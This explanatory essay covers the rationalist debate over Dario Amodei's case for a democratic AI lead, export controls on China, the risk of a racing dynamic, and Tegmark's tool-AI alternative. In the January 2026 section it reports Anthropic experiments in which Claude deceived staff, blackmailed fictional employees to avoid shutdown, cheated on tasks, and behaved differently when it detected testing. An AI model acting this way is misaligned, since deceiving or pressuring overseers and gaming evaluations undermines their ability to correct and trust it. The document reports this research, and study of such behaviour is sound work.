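# Rationalist criticism of Dario Amodei's case for a democratic lead in AI

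## What Amodei proposed and who answered him

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In October 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in advanced AI, and in January 2025 he argued that American restrictions on chip sales to China could help secure it. Some of the sharpest objections came from people who share his worries about AI. They feared that such advocacy encourages a race between the United States and China that neither can safely win. Others in the same circles answered that rivals would build the technology anyway, and that it was safest to be ahead of them.

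Much of the exchange took place on two rationalist forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on several blogs that share their readers and concerns. LessWrong's members write about reasoning and, increasingly, about the dangers of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members focus on AI risk. Writers in these places use two terms without defining them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

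### The entente strategy

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about the good that AI might do in medicine and in poor countries. His geopolitical proposal takes up a few paragraphs in the fourth of the essay's five parts.

Amodei writes of "powerful AI" rather than AGI, a term he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026.

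Amodei expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy or peace. Human conflict has two sides, and AI can help either. AI also seems likely to greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats already use. The outcome he most wants to avoid is close to what people on the forums call lasting authoritarianism, in which a government or small group uses AI to hold power permanently. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies.

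His "current guess" at the best way to get there is the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Laid out as steps, the plan runs as follows:

1. The democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI.
2. They scale quickly, which in practice means training larger models on more computing power as fast as they can.
3. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making chips. The hoped-for result is a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one.
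4. They use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. At the same time they share what powerful AI makes possible with a growing number of countries, which in return support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
6. As more of the world joins, the worst adversaries grow isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same bargain as everyone else.

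If all this worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991". The phrase refers to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and to Francis Fukuyama's idea from that period that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei also hoped for effects inside countries. Democracies with better AI could counter foreign propaganda and offer people information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. Over time, this might tilt governance everywhere towards democracy.

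Amodei acknowledged that the plan would be difficult. He said it would need close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance of carrot and stick. The plan also depends heavily on step 6. The coalition can carry out steps 1 to 4 by itself, but step 6 is up to its rivals, who could respond to isolation by speeding up their own AI development.

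### The argument for export controls

Amodei's second essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), argued that recent releases by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made US export controls more important than before. These controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek had released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, the following month. Both came close to the best American models on some tasks, apparently for much less money, and the share price of the American chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%. One could take this to mean that the controls had failed. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before the essay, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser.

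Amodei starts by noting that a model's performance improves fairly smoothly as a company spends more on training it. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. An improvement that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. He guessed that such improvements together raise efficiency about fourfold every year.

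Amodei thinks AI will not soon need fewer chips, even though the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling. He argues that smarter systems are so valuable that companies put all the savings into training even smarter ones, so total spending rises.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with the existing trend. If costs fall fourfold in a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the American frontier, then it would be normal for V3 to cost one eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier. The famous $6 million figure covered only the training of one model. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He was writing about a competitor, and he acknowledged that the chip count came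 from a press report he could not confirm. Still, if the report was even roughly right, DeepSeek did not prove that a company can reach the frontier without many chips.

Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely appear in 2026 or 2027, a period that has now begun. Several American companies would definitely have the chips, but China might not. He argued that China's own chips would not match American ones any time soon, and that smuggling could not easily make up the difference, because it is possible to hide $1 billion of economic activity but hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He concluded that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and therefore the most important factor in which of two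 possible worlds would result.

In the bipolar world, both the United States and China have powerful AI. Amodei did not expect this balance to last. He thought that even at parity in AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, and that with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". In the unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, at least for a while. This temporary lead might become durable, since AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

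That last step contains two claims. The first is that a chip advantage produces a lead, meaning the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's. The second is that the lead, once won, reinforces itself. Amodei asserts the first with some confidence and offers the second as "at least the possibility". His hope that democracies will reach a commanding and long-lasting position depends on both.

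Amodei limited this aim in a footnote. The goal, he wrote, is to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life, since "everyone should be able to benefit from AI". This goes a little further than the first essay because the footnote does not require countries to support the coalition in exchange for these benefits.

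### Why the proposal troubled people worried about AI

Fear of losing control of AI starts from how developers make it. They train a model by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand the inner workings of the result. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, compared today's methods to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which might change what he says without changing what he wants. That may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it might not be in a system that plans better than its makers do. Nobody yet has a method that comes with a numerical bound on the risk, of the kind that regulators demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

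If that is right, time is the scarce resource, and a race uses it up. A company or country that stops for six months to test a model loses ground to one that does not. People in AI safety, including Amodei, had warned about this for years. Jordan Schneider pointed this out when he interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, and asked how the warnings fitted with Amodei's support for export controls. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he was still concerned about a race, particularly if the United States and China were equally matched.

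Anthropic's reputation made Amodei's call to scale quickly more painful to critics. People who had left OpenAI founded the company, and much of its research goes into reducing the risks of AI. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* introduced it as a "mission-first public benefit corporation", meaning it has a stated public purpose alongside profit. Such a call means something different from a man who takes the danger seriously than from a firm that thinks it is imaginary. One commenter on Tegmark's essay, who had feared a military race to AGI since their teens, wrote that they had not expected "the good guys" at Anthropic to be "pouring gasoline on it".

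Anthropic sells AI, and a policy of scaling quickly at home while keeping chips scarce abroad suits its business. Tegmark raised the possibility of a self-serving motive and remarked that tobacco and oil companies had also produced creative arguments against regulation. He then set the question aside, and his case does not depend on it.

### The replies

Tegmark gave the harshest of the early answers. He argued that the entente strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that the result is a suicide race, which every party loses if any party finishes. He proposed that countries instead pursue tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Each government would set safety standards at home, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would hold AGI back until its developers could show that it is controllable. He expects the United States and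 China each to want this out of self-interest, since neither government wants a domestic company to build an AI that overthrows it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, was friendlier. In *AI #86* (2024), he wrote that he liked *Machines of Loving Grace* "a lot" overall. But he found the governance part bizarre because Amodei assumes that people have kept control of AI and then asks which people will rule. He added that the first problem with the plan is how its targets would respond when they learn about it. Amodei had published the plan on his own website, where they could read it. Students of international relations would call the problem a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its defence look like threats to another, which responds in kind.

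Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is harder to classify. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he doubted that anyone "wins" a technology as one wins a race. Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world. The argument depended on AI being a normal technology, no more important than electricity or the car. In the later *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander accepted the race framing for the sake of the post and firmly supported export controls. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add perhaps 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model, while selling advanced chips to China could shrink America's advantage in computing power from 10–30x to about 2x. He wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously will be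 reluctant to let dictators have it.

The main texts appeared in this order:

- **October 2024:** Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*. Tegmark's reply and Mowshowitz's newsletter are both out by the 17th.
- **January 2025:** Amodei publishes *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.
- **February 2025:** the legal and security site Lawfare carries the interview by Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, on the 5th.
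- **Late 2025:** Alexander's post on safety and the race appears, with an audio version from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) on 2 December.

Other contributions came after the first exchange. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the EA Forum, set aside the usual safety worries and argued on geopolitical grounds that the United States should not try to win. Tegmark described the safety community as splitting into camps, one of which he labelled "Race to superintelligence safely". Amodei wrote a companion essay about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

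### Where the two sides part

In its strongest form, the critics' argument is that a country gains nothing by building AGI first until somebody knows how to control it, because that country would simply be where control was lost. They add that a public plan to build it first gives China a strong reason to hurry, and that hurrying makes a disaster likely.

The defenders, by contrast, expect someone to build powerful AI because commercial and military incentives are too strong for all the world's developers to hold back. Amodei called its basic development seemingly inevitable unless the risks derail everything. They argue that a democracy with a sufficient lead can take the time to be careful and set the terms on which others receive the technology, but can do neither if it gets there second or at the same time as an authoritarian rival.

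The argument is heated, but these claims conflict over only part of the entente strategy. Tegmark mainly objects to step 2, scaling quickly, while Alexander is enthusiastic about step 3, keeping chips from China. A person could consistently support step 3 without step 2, hoping to use the lead to proceed more cautiously.

The deeper disagreement came out in the comments under *The Hopium Wars*. A commenter called Noosphere89 suggested that the crux is whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei thinks the second far more likely. Another commenter replied that the two dangers are linked, because a dictator can only use AI to rule forever if the AI obeys him:

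P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, given control) × P(control)

Suppose two people agree that, if humans keep control of AI, the chance of lasting authoritarianism is 50%. The first thinks humans have a 90% chance of keeping control, so she puts the overall chance of authoritarianism at 45% and the chance of losing control at 10%. A democratic lead looks urgent to her. The second thinks humans have a 20% chance of keeping control, so his figures are 10% and 80%, and the lead hardly matters to him. They have the same views about China and dictators, and disagree only on the technical question of how likely humans are to keep control of AI.

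Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even someone who fears authoritarianism far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said both countries could keep developing powerful tools that they know how to control, and deter each other as they do now. Noosphere89 agreed that fear of authoritarianism doesn't justify a race between companies, but thought the evidence that China's leaders worry about AI risk was fairly weak, and doubted it would persuade anyone whose main fear is a world dictatorship.

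## What the essays say and leave out

The exchange between Tegmark and Noosphere89 centered on how likely people are to keep control of powerful AI. Amodei didn't estimate that likelihood in his first two essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* explicitly set the question aside, and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* never raised it. Some critics considered this omission a bigger weakness in his case for a democratic lead than anything he wrote about China. He returned to the subject at length in 2026, so a few of the early complaints no longer apply to his position.

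### Assuming a can opener

Mowshowitz criticized Amodei's first essay for assuming aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want. He compared the essay to an old joke in which an economist, stranded on a desert island with tinned food and nothing to open it, begins his solution with "Assume a can opener." Amodei describes the cures and economic growth that aligned AI could bring, but not how anyone would create such AI.

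Amodei says at the start of his essay that he is sketching a world in which everything goes right, and that the risks are what stand between people and that world. Mowshowitz did not object to the exercise, but he worried that readers would mistake it for a baseline forecast. He expected that, by default, nobody would solve alignment and control.

Mowshowitz found the assumption strangest in the pages on peace and governance, where Amodei takes human control for granted and then asks whether democracies or autocracies will benefit. He thought that how people keep control, if they do, is "intimately tied" to who ends up ruling. Without knowing the method, it is hard to say who would be in charge. If people keep control by having one government supervise every large data centre, that government holds most of the power that Amodei wants to see in the right hands. If they do it by never building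 systems above a certain level of ability, the coalition has no country of geniuses to use.

The assumption also weakens this part of the essay more than the rest. Amodei's prediction that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 describes what happens once people have AI under control. The entente strategy is advice about what to do before then. Democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips without knowing whether anyone can control the result. If control fails, following that advice may have helped cause the failure, whereas the biology forecast would only be wrong.

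Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the essay to a plan for wonderful light shows made from nuclear explosions of any shape. "Building the nuke is not the hard part, it's controlling the explosion," he wrote. Mowshowitz thought the analogy was apt but went too far. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, took Amodei's side. He said AI developers need an answer to what future they are fighting for, and he mostly agreed with Amodei's. Critch was 97% sure that the control problem is not intractable, but still gave a 25% chance that nobody solves it. Mowshowitz called the 97% absurd and noted that Anthropic itself claims far less certainty.

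Amodei's second assumption is that for 5 to 10 years AI will be somewhat better than the best humans while economies and governments carry on more or less as they do now. Commenters on LessWrong asked why AI would stop at that level. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he wrote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that slow experiments and institutions will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. An Anthropic employee, commenting in a personal capacity, added that people may not want things to change any faster. Someone else objected that holding AI to a comfortable pace would take unprecedented international coordination because the technology has such obvious military value, but thought a US-backed entente might be able to impose it on the rest of the world with enormous effort.

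That suggestion would make the entente a means of slowing AI down. Amodei did not propose this, and Tegmark read him as proposing nearly the opposite.

Amodei also did not discuss what the excluded countries might do other than give up competing. Haydn Belfield, whose reaction Mowshowitz reprinted, pointed out that they could instead seek an agreement or make their own threats, including sanctions, cyber-attacks and blockades. Belfield caricatured the plan as telling the Chinese Communist Party about a long-term scheme for containment and regime change and asking it not to get upset.

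### Searching for "extinction"

One LessWrong commenter tried a cruder test, searching Anthropic's website and Amodei's, and reported that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared on either site. They found "existential" or "existentially" only three times, once in a description of another organisation's work. Anthropic wrote instead of "catastrophic" risk, which most readers could take to mean something far less serious, such as $100 million of damage. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned both extinction and human disempowerment in the second paragraph of its page on controlling superintelligence.

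The commenter knew that a word search could not show what Amodei believed, and thought he probably did take the threat seriously. The complaint was that Anthropic had published almost nothing on extinction, even though many people had joined the company because they trusted that its leaders cared about it. Amodei, meanwhile, had written a long essay on health, poverty and meaning. The commenter called this "heavily filtered" and blamed the incentives of a company that sells AI.

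Two counterexamples came up in the replies. In July 2023 Amodei submitted written testimony to the US Senate that treated existential risk as a serious possibility. The same year he signed a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Both make it hard to argue that he was concealing his view. A weaker version of the objection still stands, since more people read a company's website than its Senate testimony. Another reply was that a public essay has room for only so much nuance. The commenter answered that this might explain one essay but not all of Anthropic's published writing. The Anthropic employee did not see the omission as dishonest and said that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay reflected what Amodei believed.

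The commenter had considered a more innocent explanation but thought it unlikely: that Amodei was taking his subjects out of order and would soon write just as thoroughly about the dangers. Amodei did so 15 months later. By then, others at Anthropic had become more open about the dangers. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, wrote in *Import AI 431* (2025) that he was optimistic about aligning AI but that "success isn't certain". Amodei told the news site Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that by September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was putting the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

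The objection no longer describes how Anthropic talks. It was reasonable in the months when Amodei first argued for a lead over China, because he had not yet set out the dangers in comparable detail.

### The second essay and loss of control

Amodei does not discuss loss of control in the DeepSeek essay, or mention alignment or safety testing. He does use the word "existentially," but about export controls, which he calls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

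The omission is striking because Amodei expects such powerful systems so soon. In both the bipolar and the unipolar world he describes, the AI does what its owners want, and the danger comes from who those owners are. This amounts to setting the probability of control at 100% in the previous section's calculation.

Amodei remarks that self-improving AI might make a temporary lead durable, and he mentions self-improvement only as an advantage for whoever is ahead. People who worry about loss of control fear the same process, because each generation of AI would help build the next, possibly faster than humans could check the work.

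In Amodei's defence, he was only addressing whether DeepSeek's success meant that export controls had failed. Someone who thought humans would probably lose control of AI could accept his whole answer and still want export controls, since fewer giant data centres would mean fewer places where that could happen.

### What "scaling quickly" means

The dispute over whether Amodei called for a race is largely about the words "scaling quickly", which Tegmark reads as a call to race. On a milder reading, Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead mainly by slowing their rivals down, which would relieve some of the pressure at home. Amodei told Schneider that he feared a race most if the two countries were equally matched, which fits the milder reading quite well.

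The wording of the essays mostly supports Tegmark. Scaling quickly and blocking adversaries' access to chips are separate steps in the entente strategy, so the first cannot simply mean the second. Amodei was more explicit in January 2025, when he wrote that export controls are "not a way to duck the competition" and that companies in democracies must have better models than those in China "if we want to prevail". He also observed, without objecting, that AI companies spend all their cost savings on training smarter models. He evidently wanted fast development at home as well as slow development abroad.

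Tegmark treats Amodei's case for a democratic lead as a decision to build AGI whether or not anyone can control it, which goes beyond what Amodei wrote. Amodei did not say that the coalition should skip precautions, or that it should stop to take them. Neither essay specifies how large a lead would be enough or what evidence should make the coalition slow down.

A country with a two-year lead in AI could spend one year on testing and still be ahead. It could also spend both years building more powerful systems to avoid being overtaken. In the second essay, Amodei describes only one use of a lead, turning it into a durable advantage through self-improving AI, which is closer to building more powerful systems than to testing.

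### The commercial motive

Tegmark's comparison with tobacco and oil companies was a mild form of the charge that Amodei's policy serves Anthropic's business. Mikhail Samin made a harsher one in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, his LessWrong page for short posts. He told Anthropic's employees to "stop deferring to Dario on politics" and to ask whether the company's actions fit the goals they believed it had. He alleged that Anthropic had lobbied against regulation and mostly failed to support SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. Amodei has since described his own view of the bill as mixed. Samin also claimed that Clark and OpenAI's lobbyists privately tell officials much the same things about existential risk, and as evidence he invited people to ask the officials.

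A motive is a good reason to check someone's claims, especially those that only they can verify. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, but declined to give an exact number. His argument that DeepSeek was merely on trend relies partly on that figure. In the same essay he praised Claude's coding and conversational style and said that DeepSeek did not compare on some tasks. A sceptical reader can fairly discount all of this. But it would be odd to discount his argument that $100 billion of smuggling is hard to hide, because anyone can assess it without trusting him.

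A company's motive for supporting a policy also doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell more chips to China, and the two companies' opposing positions on export controls can't both be wrong just because each company stands to gain. Scott Alexander, who has no AI company, reached the same conclusion as Amodei on chips.

It is unclear whether Anthropic gains more from staying quiet about AI's dangers or from warning of them. In 2024 the LessWrong commenter suspected that commercial pressure kept the company quiet about extinction. In September 2026, Axios noted, some people took Hubinger's warning for "fear marketing" ahead of a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If a commercial motive can explain both silence and alarm, neither is much evidence of that motive.

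*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on the EA Forum, offers a way to choose between these theories. According to a summary of the post, the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismiss extinction risk, while the warnings come from specialised AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began to play the risk down as his company grew and investors and regulators pressed harder. The post also cites private conversations and old statements as signs that the founders' fears are genuine. If this is right, money tends to make executives quieter about extinction, which supports the commenter's suspicion better than it supports the marketing theory.

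Some of what Amodei now proposes would cost Anthropic money. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's, and for governments to be able to block their release. It also suggests that governments could tax the relevant companies to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. A cynic could answer that rich companies cope with regulation better than poor ones. This objection has some force, although the transparency laws Anthropic backed in 2025 exempt smaller developers.

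### What the forums recorded

The discussion on rationalist forums is too uneven to treat this criticism as their collective verdict. A LessWrong link post reproduces *Machines of Loving Grace* for members to discuss, but surprisingly few of its comments, which number at least 19, concern the entente strategy. The first complaint was that Amodei's future was too tame. The discussion then moved to whether AI could multiply energy production by 10<sup>15</sup>, and later to the physical limits of efficient computing. Most of the argument about China took place in a long dispute under Tegmark's separate post, where he answered some of the comments.

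The few surviving comments on the link post for the DeepSeek essay are mostly technical. One person wondered why Amodei had left out R1-Zero, a sibling of R1 that some researchers considered more important. Another could not reconcile Nvidia's projected revenue with models that cost only tens of millions of dollars to train. No one in these comments mentioned the AI race or loss of control.

The best comment there said that if AI smarter than almost all humans appeared in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries could steal it almost immediately. The most charitable answer was that those countries might not have enough chips to run many copies. Theft is a problem for Amodei's unipolar world because export controls cannot stop someone from copying a file. He addressed it in June 2026 by proposing strong security standards to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained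 model.

The comments are a useful source of arguments, but neither they nor the votes measure what people on the forums think. Readers who agree with a post often have nothing to add, and two people who keep arguing can double the length of a thread. A new argument whose author replies to comments will also draw more discussion than a repost of someone else's essay. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users. The reactions that Mowshowitz collected in October 2024 ranged from Critch, who loved Amodei's vision, to the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who called the rhetoric coming from groups like Anthropic "warmongering".

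### January 2026: the dangers

*The Adolescence of Technology* gives the account of the risks that the commenter who did the word search had not expected to see soon. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared in about 2027. He lists "autonomy risks", his term for loss of control, first, ahead of terrorism and dictatorship. He writes that such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to.

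Amodei backs this up with Anthropic's own experiments. Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and the model deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. He also imagines stranger failures, such as an AI that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals.

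He is careful about what follows from this. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, which he considers a vague theory that people have mistaken for proof. His own claim is that AI is becoming more intelligent and more able to act alone while remaining hard to control, and that this is dangerous enough without a specific story of how things go wrong. His remedies are:

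- better methods of training an AI's character
- research into the inner workings of models
- monitoring models in use and publishing any problems
- laws, starting with ones that make companies disclose their safety practices

Amodei comes close to his critics' view when he writes that the commercial race between AI companies will make it increasingly hard to focus on autonomy risks, and that he believes legislation is the only solution. In 2024, Tegmark had made the same argument about countries. Amodei may treat the two races differently because a government can bind all the companies in its country, while no government can bind both the United States and China. But it is not obvious why competition would make companies careless and not governments.

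In his review, Mowshowitz called the essay good in many respects and "a mild positive update on Anthropic". He thought it would work well for someone who knew the basics but had not thought much about them. He mainly criticized the way Amodei treated people more worried than himself, and the lack of stronger calls to action.

The first criticism seems fair. Amodei uses "doomerism" for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and the main pessimistic position he argues against is that disaster is inevitable. Many people who worry about AI hold a weaker view. Hubinger, who works at Amodei's company, thinks the probability of extinction within a decade is more than 10%, which is alarming but far from inevitable. On the second criticism, Amodei thought governments should intervene as lightly as possible until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger, which might then justify much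 more significant action.

### June 2026: the coalition again

Five months later he thought much of that evidence had arrived. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities Amodei said could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for binding rules, and it also brings back the coalition of democracies. The main differences from the 2024 plan are these:

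| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Block or delay adversaries' access | Deny them to adversaries, share them freely among members |
| Military | "Robust military superiority", used as a stick | Members defend one another with AI and share intelligence |
| Condition of joining | Support the strategy to promote democracy | Meet common standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression |
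| Loss of control | Set aside | One of four risks that outside experts must test for |
| Hoped-for end | Rivals stop competing and take the bargain | The whole world joins, or democracies "contain and outcompete" the most repressive regimes |

In 2024 Amodei wrote mainly about the danger of autocracies abroad. He has since also become more wary of his own side. He wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and worries that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

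The new testing rules bring Amodei's position closer to Tegmark's, and Amodei now uses Tegmark's comparison with drugs and aircraft. But Tegmark would hold back AGI itself, while Amodei would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. This may not prevent a company from building the model and using it internally.

His plan also relies on tests that he had given good reasons to doubt. In January he reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect when it was being tested. Researchers had also altered an experimental model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. He concluded that pre-release testing is much less certain if models can behave well only while they are being tested. This matters most for loss of control, because a dangerous model might have a reason to behave well during tests.

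Amodei was, if anything, firmer on China than before. He credited export controls with a major part of America's lead and wanted them tighter. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. That prospect gives China as strong a reason to prevent a democratic lead as it gives democracies to seek one. Amodei does not discuss how China might respond, although in 2024 Mowshowitz had called this the first problem with the plan. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published a summary of the proposal that described it as a blueprint for "reshaping the international order" and advised people to read it in light of Anthropic's influence.

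Amodei also does not ask anyone to slow AI development. The essay opens by comparing Congress to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello, and Amodei wants Congress to move faster. He wants policy to slow the loss of jobs, and accepts that AI may one day be enough like nuclear material to need harsher measures, but warns against getting ahead of the evidence. He called for the industry to pace itself three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

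## Game theory: when racing is rational

Tegmark's main argument against the entente strategy is that a government that understood its own interests would not try to build AGI, whatever its rivals did. Many readers of *The Hopium Wars* accepted most of his premises but doubted this conclusion. The conclusion depends on a few probabilities, and some values of those probabilities make racing the better choice even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

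### The suicide race

The argument has four steps:

1. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
2. An AGI that nobody controls would take power from everyone, including the country that built it.
3. Both countries therefore lose if either of them finishes the race.
4. A government that understands this will hold AGI back at home out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty.

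Step 1 compares two speeds, so it does not depend on a particular date for AGI. Tegmark wrote that as recently as 2019, researchers' median forecasts had put AGI decades away, and that by 2024 people with views as different as those of Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought it likely within 5 to 15 years. Meanwhile, control had proved harder than many researchers expected. He expected the first AGI to be a hybrid that combines a language model with long-term memory, databases and tools for running code, and he called research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

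Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejected the idea that companies were keeping good plans secret, because a company that lost the race would much rather have its rival's AGI under control than out of control, and so has good reason to share. Several commenters took up the challenge. Noosphere89 proposed training models on large synthetic datasets that show human values, before or while the models become very capable. Tegmark replied that the plan included no proofs or numerical bounds on the risk. Noosphere89 thought proofs unnecessary and preferred to layer several imperfect safeguards. Another commenter, who works on the problem full time, proposed making AI agents check the likely results of any major action against written principles.

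Nobody won this exchange, but if one of these plans has a fair chance of working, step 1 holds only with some probability, and racing is a gamble rather than certain suicide. The full-time researcher said much the same, but added that a plan that might work does not justify going at full speed.

Almost two years before Tegmark's essay, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had used the phrase "suicide race" and worked out the difference in numbers. In her games, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player ten. Her third game is a mixture, with a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. The payoffs to one player are:

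| | Both build | Only you build | Only they build | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race you do better by building, whatever the other player does. The suicide race reverses this, so you always do better by not building, which is Tegmark's step 4. At a 50% chance of destruction, your best move is to copy the other player, and with Grace's payoffs this holds for any chance between 45% and 90%. She stressed that she had invented the numbers, and that human extinction is obviously worse than ten times the cost of some research. She wanted to show that people who say "arms race" have usually not checked which game they are in.

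### Tool AI and the word "controllable"

Refraining from AGI is attractive only if the alternative is good, and Tegmark thinks it is excellent. He argues that tool AI can provide almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, self-driving cars and individual teaching. He includes military AI in this category because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He would restrict the development of AGI as well as its sale, as governments do with research that could start a pandemic. Companies would still have a strong reason to work on controlling AGI, because whoever succeeded could make a fortune. Once the United States and China had each adopted such rules, they could harmonise them and press other countries to follow. He thought this would be worthwhile even if it meant waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

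A commenter called Gordon liked the attack on the entente but not the term "tool AI". He wrote that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. Tegmark's definition covers any AI that people can control, including agents that act independently, so "tool AI" seemed to him to be a new name for safe AI. Another commenter said that the definition begs the question. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. That is harder to show for a general assistant that manages someone's daily life, which is the product people want. Another reader asked whether the West should ban o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, since nobody could offer a confident numerical guarantee for it or its successors.

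Tegmark answered that the burden of proof would fall on companies. This makes the definition a coherent legal test, but it leaves open how many useful systems would pass. If general assistants fail, restraint means giving up far more than Tegmark suggests, but if regulators approve them on weaker evidence, the rule no longer offers the protection he wants.

Harmless tools also pose a problem. A commenter called Tamsin pointed out that a perfectly obedient assistant could help its owner build something uncontrollable. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants. Another commenter doubted that any ban could last, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving even if every large training run stopped. He expected that within ten years AGI would be in reach of small private data centres, and later of home computers. To enforce a ban, governments would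 have to watch ever smaller machines and inspect one another's secret military sites, and he did not believe they would.

### A worked example

One commenter thought Tegmark had skipped the questions that decide whether racing is rational: how likely AGI is to take over, how bad a Chinese AGI would be for the United States, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. If the United States were confident that China would race regardless, its best strategy might be to race even if a takeover was highly likely.

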